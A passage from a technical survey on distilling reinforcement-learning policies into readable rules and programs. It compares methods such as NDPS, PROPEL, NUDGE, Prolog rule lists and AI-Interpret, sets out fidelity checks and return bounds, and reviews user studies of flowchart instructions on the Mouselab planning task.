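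Verma and colleagues use this distance because the return is a poor guide for small edits. Changing one condition may make no difference or may send the car off the track. The distance to the network changes more gradually, so it can show which of two poor programs is nearer to a good one. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes NDPS as imitation learning through DAgger, and step 3 does use the same idea as DAgger.

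The acceleration program it found has a simple structure. The program targets an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise, on the simulator's scale. Both branches use the same three multipliers, 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. An engineer can see what the program controls and when it switches targets, but cannot tell from it why the last multiplier should be 48.79.

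The programs drove more smoothly than the higher-scoring networks, tolerated more noise and transferred more easily to new tracks. Verma and colleagues credit the sketch for this, since it rules out erratic programs. But some of the good driving also comes from the designer's knowledge of PID control, which is built into the sketch. NDPS is therefore better suited to problems where the designer already knows what a good solution looks like than to discovering an unfamiliar strategy. Its results also depend heavily on the starting program.

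### Rules that improve on the source policy

The learners so far try to match the source policy's actions, but some methods also change the rules to increase the return. Garrido-Merchán, for example, edits his Prolog lists automatically, a process he calls *expansion*. A program tries adding, removing or reordering clauses, and keeps an edit only if the return rises by at least a fixed margin. The census of the key-and-door task lets the program calculate each return exactly, so it never keeps an edit by luck. He also applied this test to edits that Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed for three of the lists.

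In 10 of the 15 runs with undertrained source policies, the unedited list had a lower return than the stochastic source policy. After at most two edits, the list had a higher return than the source policy in all 15 runs, by an average of 0.100. Fourteen of these lists reached the maximum possible return of 0.812.

But the edited rules no longer describe the network. The top-action version of these policies, which the rules were meant to imitate, often failed to reach the goal, while the edited lists always reached it. An auditor who read the edited list as a description of the policy would wrongly conclude that the policy never gets stuck.

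Fidelity was low even before the editing. The unedited lists differed from the top-action version in about 29% of cases, and the edited lists in about 32%, with states weighted by how often the top-action version visits them. With fully trained source policies, the expansion stage accepted no edits, but the lists already earned more than both the stochastic policy and its top-action version, so they must have differed from both somewhere. A researcher who wants both a description and a better policy should keep a separate version of the rules for each, and report fidelity for the description and return for the better policy.

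AI-Interpret uses the return only as a pass mark and never edits a formula to raise it.

PROPEL, the 2019 successor to NDPS, moves further from describing an existing policy. Garrido-Merchán characterises it as mirror descent, which alternates between improving a solution in a space where improvement is easy and projecting it back into the space of allowed solutions. Each round, PROPEL combines the program with a neural network, trains the combination on reward, and then finds a program that imitates the result. Because the target changes every round, the final program does not describe any one policy that existed beforehand.

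NUDGE, introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023), trains logical rules directly on reward and uses a trained network only to select promising candidates. The search starts with very simple rules and lengthens them one condition at a time. It scores each rule as a complete policy by multiplying the rule's probability for each action by the network's, adding up the products and averaging the totals over many states. Suppose that in one state the network gives "jump" a probability of 0.7 and "stay" 0.3. A rule that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 scores $0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$ in that state, while a rule that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.34.

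NUDGE then gives the best candidates random weights and trains these weights to increase the return. One of its example rules is to go right if the agent has no key and the key is on its right. Delfosse and colleagues report that the resulting policies outperformed purely neural ones and still performed well when the starting position and problem size changed. Each rule is readable, but the action depends on a weighted combination of rules, so a reader has to consider the weights too. The weights are trained on reward, so they describe the new logical policy and not the network that guided the search.

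### A benchmark of 40,000 distilled policies

Most of these methods come with their own tasks and their own measure of readability, which makes them hard to compare. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They took trained networks from a public collection and imitated them with four classes of policy:

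- linear policies, which choose actions from weighted sums of the measurements
- ordinary decision trees, in which each test uses one measurement
- oblique trees, in which a test can combine several measurements
- small neural networks

Different sizes of tree and network brought the total to 15 settings. The researchers used DAgger, Q-DAgger (which adds VIPER's weights) and *behaviour cloning*, which learns only from the source policy's own runs. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games in which the input is a list of objects instead of pixels. This produced about 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for classic control and only about 400 for Atari.

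DAgger did best on the control problems and the robots, and Q-DAgger did best on the Atari games. Behaviour cloning was clearly worse than DAgger wherever the researchers tried both. They left Q-DAgger out of the robot tests because it needs values for a finite list of actions, and they did not try behaviour cloning on Atari. The Atari result therefore compares two methods with five repetitions each, which is modest support for VIPER's weights.

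No class of policy was best everywhere. Small networks tended to get the highest rewards in classic control, and trees in the Atari games. The imitations almost always matched their source policies on the classic control problems, but they fell short on average on the robot tasks and Atari games, even with the best imitation method.

To measure readability without human subjects, Kohler and colleagues translate every policy into plain Python that performs one operation after another, a step they call *unfolding*. They then measure how long the program takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got almost identical scores regardless of their size, because optimised library code hid the differences.

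Running time and program size can rank the readability of policies differently. A large tree is quick to run because each decision follows only one path, but the whole tree takes up a lot of space. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. The appropriate measure depends on whether the reader wants to check one decision or understand the whole policy.

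Neither measure reflects what a rule means. A test such as "measurement 3 is above 0.148" may run as fast as "the agent is facing the key", and a predicate that runs a route planner internally would make a program slow even if the predicate's name is clear. The benchmark also contains no DNF formulas, ILASP rules or Prolog lists. Its results support trying several classes of policy on a new task, but they don't show whether a logical rule learner would beat a tree there.

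The choice therefore depends mainly on what the rules are for:

| Purpose | Learner | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach people a strategy with many equally good actions | AI-Interpret | A short formula that can allow several actions | Drops behaviour that is hard to describe |
| Prove properties of a controller | VIPER | A tree with one action per state | May need hundreds or thousands of nodes |
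| Find a compact set of rules for each action | ILASP | If-then rules | Hard search; equally good actions count as wrong |
| Get a program that people can run and edit | Ordered Prolog list | Clauses tried from the top | Clauses depend on their order; many needed for numerical control |
| Set a quantity such as acceleration | NDPS | A short program with tuned numbers | Needs a sketch from someone who knows the general solution |
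| Get a better readable policy | Prolog expansion, PROPEL or NUDGE | Rules or programs chosen for their return | No longer describes the source policy |

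## Checking the rules by running them

The rules from any of these learners are a program, so a researcher can run them in the task and compare their returns, their individual decisions, or both with those of the source policy. Each kind of check misses certain errors. The increasing variance tree is small enough that a reader can work out some of these errors by hand.

### The return ratio

The simplest check is the *return ratio*, the return of the rule policy divided by the return of the source policy. Skirzyński and colleagues use it in AI-Interpret, with a pass mark of 0.7.

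The hand calculation for the rule "click hidden leaves until a 48 appears", which gave a return of 39.68, rests on two averages. The first is the number of clicks. The player always makes the first click, makes the second only if the first leaf was not a 48 (probability 3/4), and so on through the six leaves, which gives

$$1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 3.29$$

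The second is the average value of the best leaf in the 17.8% of runs where no leaf holds 48. Each leaf in those runs holds -48, -24 or 24 with equal probability. The best leaf is 24 with probability 0.9122, -24 with probability 0.0864 and -48 with probability 0.0014, so its average value is 19.75.

The published figure of 39.17 belongs to the version that goes on to open the six inner nodes when no leaf shows a 48, which costs more than it brings in. The two inner nodes of a branch add between -12 and 12 points to its routes, which can never lift a branch whose best leaf is -24 above one whose best leaf is 24. They only help the player choose between branches that are level, so the gain depends on how many of the three branches have a 24:

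| Branches with a 24 | Probability | Average gain from seeing the inner nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 4.38 |
| 1 | 32.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 41.2% | 4.06 |
| 3 | 17.1% | 6.09 |

The weighted average is 3.10 points, about half of the 6 points that the extra clicks cost.

Simulation can easily distinguish these two rules. The leaf rule's return has a standard deviation of about 13.5 points across runs, so an average over AI-Interpret's 100,000 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.04. The half-point difference between the rules is twelve times as large. A calculation like this is worth doing where the task allows it, because it can reveal that the program differs slightly from the rule as people would read it.

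The ratio is much worse at recognising why a policy stops. Consider a player who clicks a fixed number of leaves, whatever they show, and then takes the best route. With three clicks, the best leaf is a 48 with probability 0.578 and a 24 with probability 0.297. Otherwise the player takes a route to a hidden leaf, which is worth 0 on average. The return is $0.578 \times 48 + 0.297 \times 24 - 3 \approx 31.9$. The same calculation for other numbers of clicks gives:

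| Leaves clicked | Return | Share of the optimal 39.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 43% |
| 2 | 26.5 | 66% |
| 3 | 31.9 | 80% |
| 4 | 34.9 | 87% |
| 5 | 36.6 | 91% |
| 6 | 37.0 | 93% |

With a pass mark of 0.7, every rule of three or more clicks would count as an acceptable description of the optimal policy. But the optimal policy stops when another click is no longer worth its fee, while the three-leaf player stops after three clicks whatever it has found. It stops without finding a 48 in 42% of runs, and in many others it pays for more clicks after finding one.

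A pass mark of 0.95 would exclude all six of these rules and keep the leaf rule, which reaches 99%. However, no pass mark can separate rules that earn the same amount. For example, a player who opens the leaves from left to right until a 48 appears earns exactly as much as one who opens them in random order.

### Divergence for imperfect source policies

The ratio is also a useful check only if the source policy is good. Human-Interpret describes policies fitted to people's clicks, and some of these earn very little. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of a source policy that earns $R$ in a task where the optimal policy earns $100R$. A formula that earns $50R$ has a return ratio of 50, far above any pass mark, even though it clearly describes different behaviour.

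The ratio stops making sense if the source policy loses points. Suppose a player reveals the three first-level nodes and then stops. The best of the three is worth 2.625 points on average and the clicks cost 3, so this player loses 0.375 points per round. A formula that loses ten times as much would pass with a ratio of 10, while one that earns 30 points would fail because its ratio is negative.

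Human-Interpret therefore uses the *divergence*, which compares the difference in return with the optimal return:

$$\text{div}(f) = \frac{J(\pi_f) - J(\pi)}{J(\pi_{\text{opt}})}$$

Here $J$ is the average return, $\pi_f$ is the rule policy for formula $f$, $\pi$ is the source policy and $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimal policy. The researchers set the limit at 0.2. The formula that earns $50R$ has a divergence of 0.49, so it now fails. On the increasing variance tree, the limit corresponds to about 8 points.

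The printed formula for divergence lacks an absolute value. Suppose the source policy is the three-leaf player, who earns 31.9. The rule "do not click" earns 0, so the printed formula gives it a divergence of $-31.9/39.97 \approx -0.80$. That is below the limit of 0.2, so the rule would pass, as would every other rule that earns less than the source policy. The researchers describe the limit as a maximum difference, so they presumably mean the size of the difference, $|J(\pi_f) - J(\pi)|$. With that correction, "do not click" has a divergence of 0.80 and fails.

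Even the corrected version accepts some wrong descriptions. If the leaf rule is the candidate description of the three-leaf player, its divergence is

$$\frac{39.68 - 31.88}{39.97} \approx \frac{7.8}{39.97} \approx 0.195$$

This is just inside the limit, but Human-Interpret estimates returns from 10,000 rollouts, so sampling error would sometimes push it over. The divergence is also a loose test for weak policies, because 8 points is a wide margin around a return near zero. "Do not click" has a divergence of only 0.009 from the player who reveals the three first-level nodes, although the two make different decisions from the first step.

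So the researcher has to check how well the rules fit the demonstrations, even when the returns are close. The leaf rule contradicts 28% of the three-leaf player's decisions: about 17% of all decisions are clicks made after a 48 has appeared, and 11% are stops when no 48 has appeared. LPP, the search inside AI-Interpret, would normally give such a formula a score of 0. But AI-Interpret can drop clusters of decisions that are hard to fit, and if it drops these, little except the return check would rule out the wrong formula. In the human planning study, the algorithm used only 67% of the demonstrated decisions to find its descriptions. The researcher should therefore measure fit on all the demonstrated decisions, including any the search dropped.

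### Two-way agreement

A more direct check compares decisions one at a time, and it needs to do this in both directions. Skirzyński and colleagues call their version the *formula-cluster fit*, because each source policy in their study represents a cluster of people's click sequences. It has three steps:

1. Run the rule policy 10,000 times. At every decision, look up whether the source policy would have made the same choice.
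2. Run the source policy 10,000 times. At every decision, look up whether the rules allow the choice it made.
3. Average the two percentages.

A high score here means only that the rules match the fitted policy, which may still be a poor match for the people.

The following table shows the results of all the checks so far for four pairs of policies on the increasing variance tree. The percentages are exact, were worked out by hand, and include the decision to stop.

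| Source policy | Rules | Return ratio | Divergence (absolute) | Run the rules, look up the policy | Run the policy, look up the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click three leaves, then stop | Click leaves in any order until a 48 appears | 1.2 | 0.195 | 67% | 72% |
| Click leaves from left to right until a 48 appears | Click leaves in any order until a 48 appears | 1.0 | 0 | 46% | 100% |
| Click leaves in any order until a 48 appears | Click leaves from left to right until a 48 appears | 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 46% |
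| Click the three first-level nodes, then stop | Do not click | 0 | 0.009 | 0% | 25% |

The second and third rows show why checking in only one direction is not enough. In the second row, the rules omit the source policy's left-to-right order. They still allow everything the policy does, so running the policy gives a perfect score. The omission shows up only when the rules run, because they often click a leaf that the policy would have left for later.

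The rules in the third row have the opposite fault. They impose an order that the source policy doesn't, but the policy could also have made every click they produce. Running the rules therefore gives 100%, and the fault appears only when the policy runs.

These two faults need different remedies, but the average is 73% in both rows, which is a reason to report both percentages as well. The average can also make an empty description look partly successful. In the human planning study, the description "terminate or click on some random nodes" allows every action, yet its average is 0.53. Because it accepts whatever the source policy does, one of its two figures should be 1. That would make the other about 0.06, close to what a player would get by guessing among 13 possible actions.

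The descriptions in that study averaged 84%, or 86% when larger clusters counted for more. The rule "click leaves until a 48 appears or every leaf is visible" scored 0.88 against the policies it described. Ten thousand rollouts in each direction make such figures precise, but they don't cover behaviour too rare to occur in the rollouts.

### Why activation rate is not enough

Veronese and colleagues measure the *activation rate* in only one direction, by running the policy and looking up the rules. A rule that produces "speed up" in every state therefore scores 100% for speeding up at the intersection. Adding similar rules for the other two actions gives every action a perfect rate, even though the rules then carry no information about the policy.

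The activation rate measures recall but not precision. Precision is the share of the rules' "speed up" outputs that occur on steps where the policy also sped up. If the policy speeds up in only 20 of 100 steps, a rule that always fires has a precision of 20%. A researcher can calculate precision from the same recorded steps with almost no extra work.

The rate for a whole rule set is also hard to interpret. Veronese and colleagues write that it is the sum of the rates for the separate actions, which could reach 400% for their warehouse robots' four actions. The peak of almost 30% they report for the warehouse is therefore more likely to be an average, but the definition is unclear on this point.

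Another of the paper's measures, *semantic distance*, comes closer to what is needed. It is the fraction of two rule sets' combined conclusions in a given state that only one of them produces. The paper uses it to compare rules extracted from different robots or from different stages of training. Applying it to the policy's single action and the set of actions that the rules produce would penalise rules that fire too often. Rules that always produce all three driving actions would get a distance of 0.67 instead of a perfect score, because the policy chooses only one of the three.

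Two of the paper's experiments usefully supplement any agreement check. In one, the researchers scrambled the constants in one kind of test at a time, such as changing "carrying a marked shelf" to "carrying an unmarked shelf", and recomputed the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they scrambled the tests for what the robot carries and where the marked shelves are, which suggests that those tests are informative. This method would also expose a rule that always fires, because it has no tests to scramble and its perfect rate would not change.

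In the other experiment, the researchers computed the activation rates of rules learned in a warehouse with 32 shelves on runs from other versions of the task. The rates generally fell, particularly in the warehouse with 80 shelves, but the rate for loading a shelf stayed high. Repeating an agreement check in a new setting shows whether the rules captured something general or only the layout in which the policy was recorded. But if the activation rate is the only measure, rules that recommend loading too readily would also appear to transfer well.

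### A worst-case bound on the lost return

Agreement with the network gives every decision the same weight, although some decisions matter far more than others. On the 8×8 DoorKey grid, Garrido-Merchán's Prolog list disagreed with the network in about 9% of states but earned 0.950, compared with 0.966 for the network. In LunarLander, the lander kept crashing under rules learned from the network's own runs, even as the rules' agreement with the network rose. A researcher therefore needs to know how much disagreements can reduce the return, as well as how often they occur.

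Garrido-Merchán proves a bound for rules that give one action per state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of states in which the rules and the top-action version of the source policy disagree, weighted by how often that version visits each state. (Later visits count for less, because of the discount factor $\gamma$.) If no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, then

$$J(\text{source}) - J(\text{rules}) \le \frac{2 R_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

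The bound has the same form as the quadratic bound for imitation learning, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the number of steps. When $\gamma = 0.99$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a disagreement of 1%, the bound is $2 R_{\max} \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 200 R_{\max}$. Every policy's return lies between $-100 R_{\max}$ and $100 R_{\max}$, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most $200 R_{\max}$ anyway, and the bound adds no information. The same is true whenever $\varepsilon \ge 1-\gamma$.

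In the key-and-door task, the disagreement rate would have to be far below that level to give a useful guarantee. Because $R_{\max}$ is 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require disagreement in no more than about 5 of every million visits. The rules disagreed with fully trained source policies in 5% of visits. At that rate, the bound allows a loss of 994 points, although returns in this task lie between about -1 and 0.812.

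### The advantage-gap certificate

The bound is loose because it treats every disagreement as if it were the worst possible mistake. Garrido-Merchán's *advantage-gap certificate* uses the actual loss from each disagreement.

The proof uses an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It concerns runs in which the source policy makes the first $t$ decisions and the rules make the rest. With $t = 0$, the run earns the return of the rules, and as $t$ grows, its return approaches that of the source policy. Increasing $t$ by one gives the source policy one more decision, in the state it has just reached. If the rules would choose a different action there, the average return changes by the *advantage* of the source policy's action, which is the return from taking that action and then following the rules, minus the return from following the rules immediately. Otherwise, the return stays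 the same. These changes add up to exactly the difference between the source policy's return and that of the rules.

The three-leaf player and the leaf rule provide an example. Mouselab has no discounting, so it is enough to count how often each kind of disagreement occurs in a run of the three-leaf player:

| Three-leaf player | Leaf rule | Times per run | Advantage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
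| Clicks after a 48 has appeared | Stop | 0.69 | -1 | -0.69 |
| Stops after three leaves without a 48 | Keep clicking leaves | 0.42 | -16.88 | -7.12 |
| Total | | 1.11 | | -7.81 |

The advantage in the second row compares stopping after three leaves without a 48, which is worth 16.89 points on average because the best leaf in view is usually a 24, with following the leaf rule from there, which averages 33.77. The total of -7.81 matches the difference between the two returns, 31.88 and 39.68, apart from rounding.

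The breakdown also shows that stopping too early accounts for 91% of the gap, although needless clicks are more common. If every disagreement lost 40 points, as stopping before the first click does, the bound would be about 44, more than the optimal policy earns.

For a task with discounting, the identity is

$$J(\text{source}) - J(\text{rules}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s \in D} d(s)\, A(s)$$

where $D$ is the set of states in which the two disagree, $d(s)$ is the discounted share of its time that the source policy spends in state $s$, and $A(s)$ is the advantage of its action there. The certificate replaces each $A(s)$ with its size, $|A(s)|$, so that gains and losses can't cancel out. The older bound goes further and replaces every $A(s)$ with $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest value it could have. That step introduces the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

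The weights $d(s)$ come from the source policy's visits, but the certificate also depends on what the rules do elsewhere, through the advantages. If a wrong action takes the rules into a part of the task that the source policy never visits, and they fail there, the failure lowers the value of following the rules and makes the advantage of the source policy's action large. A disagreement can therefore greatly reduce performance even if it is rare.

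Garrido-Merchán computed both bounds for fifteen training runs under each of two conditions. The figures are averages over the middle half of the results:

| Source policies | Rules | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Advantage-gap certificate | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Unedited | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Training stopped early | Unedited | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
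| Training stopped early | Edited for return | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

With fully trained policies, the certificate was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700. It equalled the actual gap because, in all fifteen runs, the source policy's action was never better than the rules' action where they disagreed. The rules were therefore at least as good as the top-action policy, and the gap of 0.073 was in their favour. In this case, a one-sided version of the certificate, which counts only positive advantages, guarantees that the rules perform no worse than that policy.

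The unedited rules from the undertrained policies are a harder case because some of their departures from the source policy helped and others hurt. At least one departure hurt in ten of the fifteen runs. The certificate adds up the sizes of both kinds, so it came out at twice the actual gap.

As a single number, the certificate adds less than the factor of 13,700 suggests, because anyone who can compute it can also compute both returns exactly by the same method and subtract one from the other. The certificate can at best equal that difference. It does add a list of the disagreements and the return lost at each one, which shows where the rules need another condition and where the mismatch is harmless. The certificate doesn't measure how similar the rules are to the policy. If the rules click leaves in any order and the source policy clicks them from left to right, every advantage is 0, and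 so is the certificate, although more than half of the rules' decisions differ from the policy's. Two-way agreement is still necessary if the rules are supposed to describe the policy.

Computing the certificate exactly requires a finite environment whose transition probabilities and rewards are all known. The program lists every reachable state and writes one equation for each. The equation says that the value of following the rules from that state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Solving these equations gives the value of every state, and a similar system gives how often the source policy visits each state. The key-and-door task has 16,944 states, and the time for a straightforward solution grows with the cube of the number of states. Garrido-Merchán puts the practical range at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 states.

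Larger tasks require estimates from rollouts, which have a margin of error. If the simulator can return to a saved state, a researcher can still estimate how much an individual disagreement between the rules and the source policy affects the return. The researcher starts many runs from the state where they disagree and compares the average return when the source policy chooses the first action and the rules choose the rest with the average when the rules choose every action. Testing even a few dozen of the most frequently visited disagreements can show whether the rules differ from the policy in harmless details or in the decisions that determine the return.

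## Turning the formula into instructions people can follow

Even a formula that passes every check can be awkward for a person to use. A program can test a DNF formula on all twelve nodes of the Mouselab tree in an instant, but a person has to think of a click before checking whether it satisfies the formula. The formula also contains no instruction to stop, so the person has to notice when no click satisfies it.

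Becker and colleagues call such a description *static*, because it lists the conditions under which an action is allowed. A *procedural* description lists the actions in order. Suppose a player begins with the first-level nodes and then clicks anywhere. The formula for this behaviour is static, so a reader has to work out that one group of tests applies until all the first-level nodes are visible and the other applies afterwards.

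### A flowchart of questions

AI-Interpret's formulas come from decision trees, so the simplest translation is to draw the tree and replace each predicate with a question. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the questions by hand. They reworded predicates about the whole situation one by one and used set patterns for comparisons, which produced questions such as "is this node the deepest among the hidden nodes?" They revised the wording after pilot studies.

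People using the chart for the increasing variance tree check whether the node is on the highest level that still has hidden nodes, and whether the last click revealed a 48. Each path ends in "Click it" or "Don't click it". At the start, a leaf passes both checks, while a first-level node fails the first.

The flowchart keeps the logic of the formula, so the translation can't change the rule unless a question misstates a predicate. But the flowchart remains static, and the player still has to propose a node and answer the questions about it before every click.

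### Rules with an order in time

To write the rule as ordered steps, Becker and colleagues use *linear temporal logic* (LTL). An ordinary logical formula is true or false at one moment, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of moments. For example, "(leaf AND NOT observed) UNTIL 48 seen" is true of a run that opens hidden leaves up to the moment a 48 appears. Becker and colleagues take three operators from LTL (NEXT, UNTIL and UNLESS) and add two of their own (HOLD and LOOP):

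| Operator | What the player does | How the text expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| A NEXT B | Finish A, then start B | A new numbered step |
| A UNTIL c | Keep doing A until c becomes true | "Repeat this step until c" |
| A UNLESS c | Do A, but stop before it if c is true | "Unless c, in which case stop at the previous step" |
| HOLD A | Keep doing A until it no longer applies | "Repeat this step as long as possible" |
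| LOOP A | Go back to A | "GOTO step" and its number |

In standard LTL, "A unless c" means only that A holds for as long as c has not happened. Here, UNLESS marks the point where some runs end early. The result, a *procedural formula*, uses the predicates of the original DSL but arranges them in time.

### How DNF2LTL finds the steps

The algorithm that converts a DNF formula into a procedural one is called DNF2LTL. A DNF formula doesn't state which of its groups comes first, so the algorithm has to recover the order from the demonstrations. It also needs a list of predicates that may serve as "until" and "unless" conditions, and an optional list of predicates to leave out of the text. It works as follows:

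1. Split the formula at each OR and remove the unwanted predicates. The formula for the two-phase player gives group A, for hidden first-level nodes, and group B, for any hidden node after that.
2. Find the order of the groups. A run that opens the three first-level nodes and then two leaves follows the pattern A, A, A, B, B. If A stops being true just as B becomes true in at least one run, the program draws an arrow from A to B. It then follows the arrows to build the longest sequences it can. If the arrows lead back to an earlier group, the sequence ends in a loop.
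3. Find the conditions for moving on. The program looks for a permitted predicate, or two joined by OR, that is false throughout A and true when B begins. Here "all first-level nodes observed" qualifies. If several conditions qualify, the program picks the one that makes the recorded runs most probable. If none does, it uses HOLD, or tries again with the unwanted predicates restored.
4. Join the groups with NEXT. If the data contain several different sequences, each one gets its own formula.

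If some runs end before the sequence does, the program looks for an UNLESS condition that picks out the early endings. If it finds none, it inserts a condition that is never true, so the instructions continue past the point where those runs stopped.

A second phase prunes the result by removing predicates one at a time and keeping each removal that makes the demonstrations more probable. The program prunes the formula for each sequence separately and outputs only the formula with the highest likelihood. When Skirzyński and colleagues used the algorithm in Human-Interpret, they judged each removal by how probable it made people's own clicks.

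They give the two-phase formula as a worked example, with the DNF at the start and the procedure and English at the end. The two middle stages below follow from the steps above:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| DNF | (NOT observed AND first-level AND NOT all first-level nodes observed) OR (NOT observed AND all first-level nodes observed) |
| Split | A: NOT observed AND first-level. B: NOT observed |
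| Ordered | A UNTIL all first-level nodes observed, NEXT HOLD B |
| Pruned | A UNTIL all first-level nodes observed, NEXT HOLD TRUE |
| English | 1. Click the hidden first-level nodes. Repeat until all of them are visible. 2. Stop, or click some random nodes and then stop. Repeat as long as possible. |

### A dictionary for the final wording

In the last stage, the program splits the procedural formula at each NEXT and translates each part separately by looking up a phrase for each predicate. A researcher has written these phrases with gaps for the action, the object and the reward. For example, a predicate for the top level of the tree becomes "look up the prices of the most distant hotels" when the gaps are filled with "look up", "hotels" and "the prices". The program lists negated predicates afterwards, under "Do not". TRUE and FALSE have their own phrases, because TRUE allows anything,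 including stopping, and FALSE allows no clicks.

Changing the dictionary adapts the instructions to a different audience. For scientists, Skirzyński and colleagues used the vocabulary of graph theory, with "leaves" and "roots" (their word for the first-level nodes). For the general public, Becker and colleagues used hotels and interest rates, and chose the wording that people followed best in pilot studies. The translation is automatic, but much of its clarity comes from the wording that researchers chose by hand beforehand.

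A dictionary always gives the same predicate the same phrase, so a researcher has to correct a bad phrase only once. But the resulting text can be stilted. One description from the human planning study has three steps, with an "unless" in the second and third, a condition about siblings, and a GOTO. Skirzyński and colleagues added a summary by hand, which amounts to exploring the leaves sibling by sibling until a 48 appears. Readers will probably remember the summary, but they would have to fill in the details it leaves out before they could follow it.

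### When the translation changes the rule

Ordering and pruning can both change which actions the rule allows. Under the two-phase DNF, a player must open all twelve nodes, because the rule policy stops only when the formula rejects every click. Under the English version, the player may stop any time after the first three clicks. If the player chooses at random between stopping and each hidden node, every number of further clicks from 0 to 9 is equally likely, so the average is 4.5, compared with 9 under the DNF. On the increasing variance tree, a player who stops right after the first three clicks loses points on average, while one who opens every node earns more than 30.

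The looser version may still be the better description. If the recorded runs ended at different points, a rule that requires every click gives each early stop a probability of 0. Replacing the tests in B with TRUE makes those stops possible, so the likelihood rises and pruning keeps the change.

A more consequential change occurs in the procedure that Becker and colleagues generated for the increasing variance tree:

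**(deepest among the hidden nodes) UNTIL (all leaves observed OR the previous click revealed the maximum)**

Skirzyński and colleagues' flowchart for this tree sends the player on to the lower levels if no leaf shows a 48. The procedure instead ends once all the leaves are visible, so it matches the leaf-only rule, which is slightly better.

The "until" condition probably came from the demonstrations, in which most runs end either with a 48 or with all the leaves open. The optimal policy's occasional tie-breaking clicks don't fit this pattern, but the algorithm has a threshold for such exceptions, which Skirzyński and colleagues set at 0.5 in Human-Interpret, so it can choose a condition that conflicts with many of the runs. Here the translation gained half a point. With another policy, the same mechanism could remove a rare but crucial action.

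Restricting the procedure to one sequence can have a larger effect. A policy may open the leaves first in some runs and the first-level nodes first in others. A DNF formula can allow both orders, but the final procedure keeps only the more probable one.

A researcher should therefore run the procedure again after pruning and compare its return and individual decisions with those of the source policy. The two-way check in the human planning study uses the finished procedures, but it tests the formal version, not the English. To test the wording too, someone who has not seen the formula could turn the text back into a program. If that program's choices differ from the formula's, either the text is ambiguous or the dictionary contains a mistake.

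### How well people follow the flowcharts

Skirzyński and colleagues tested their flowcharts in four online experiments. The first three each used one of the trees and compared people with and without a flowchart over ten rounds. The main measure was *click agreement*, the share of a person's clicks that the chart allows. If someone stopped too early, the missing clicks counted as disagreements. The researchers estimated the number of missing clicks from the strategy's average over 1,000 simulated runs, not from how many more clicks the chart required in that round.

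The second measure was the *expected score*, which is the total of the revealed rewards on the best route minus the click fees. It excludes luck with the nodes that stay hidden. The table gives medians, first without and then with the flowchart:

| Tree | Recruited | Analysed | Click agreement | Expected score | Return of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | 172 | 157 | 46.6%, 74.1% | 33.25, 36.80 | 39.17 |
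| Decreasing variance | 152 | 146 | 44.7%, 65.7% | 22.85, 24.45 | 28.47 |
| Constant variance | 149 | 119 | 33.5%, 54.0% | 4.00, 6.20 | 7.03 |

The rise in agreement was statistically significant for all three trees, but the rise in score was significant only for the increasing and constant variance trees (p = 0.14 for the decreasing variance tree). In the decreasing variance tree, the best strategy is to look at the nearest nodes first. Many people do this anyway, so they had less to learn from the chart.

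Many people with a flowchart still didn't follow it closely. The share who agreed with the chart more than 80% of the time was 48% for the increasing variance tree, 37% for the decreasing variance tree and 25% for the constant variance tree. On the decreasing variance tree, the chart only involves opening the three first-level nodes, yet the median score with the chart was 4 points below the rule's return.

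The constant variance chart also needed much more preparation. Participants practised its questions on partly revealed trees until they had answered each one at least 15 times with 75% accuracy, or completed ten training rounds. They then worked through the chart one question at a time. The experiment took 51 minutes on average, compared with about 8 to 10 minutes for the other two. The researchers excluded the 30 people who needed four or more attempts at a quiz. The result therefore applies to people who trained extensively and passed the quizzes, and their median agreement was still only 54%.

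In all three experiments, the flowchart groups earned money for following the chart and the comparison groups earned it for their score, so part of the gap in agreement reflects willingness to obey the chart. The flowchart groups' higher scores on two of the trees are stronger evidence, because the comparison groups had the financial incentive to score well.

The fourth experiment compared flowcharts with feedback. The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed data from 440, divided among the three trees. After each round, people in the feedback groups were told whether their first move was on the best possible route. If it wasn't, the program showed them the right direction and made them wait for a time that depended on the size of their mistake. Across all trees, median agreement was 49.8% and the median expected score was 20.10 with a flowchart, compared with 34.9% and 14.25 with feedback.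 Pay again differed between the groups in the same way.

The flowcharts did significantly better on both agreement and score for the increasing and constant variance trees, but neither difference was significant for the decreasing variance tree. The combined score is hard to interpret because the optimal returns for the three trees range from about 9 to 40. Agreement on the decreasing and constant variance trees was lower than in the earlier experiments, which the researchers attribute to a different sample and changes in the training.

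This feedback was a weak comparison because it addressed the move but not the clicks that led to it. Becker and colleagues describe earlier tutoring programs that comment on every click and significantly improved people's planning. The fourth experiment does not show whether a flowchart would work better than one of these programs.

### Ordered steps against flowcharts

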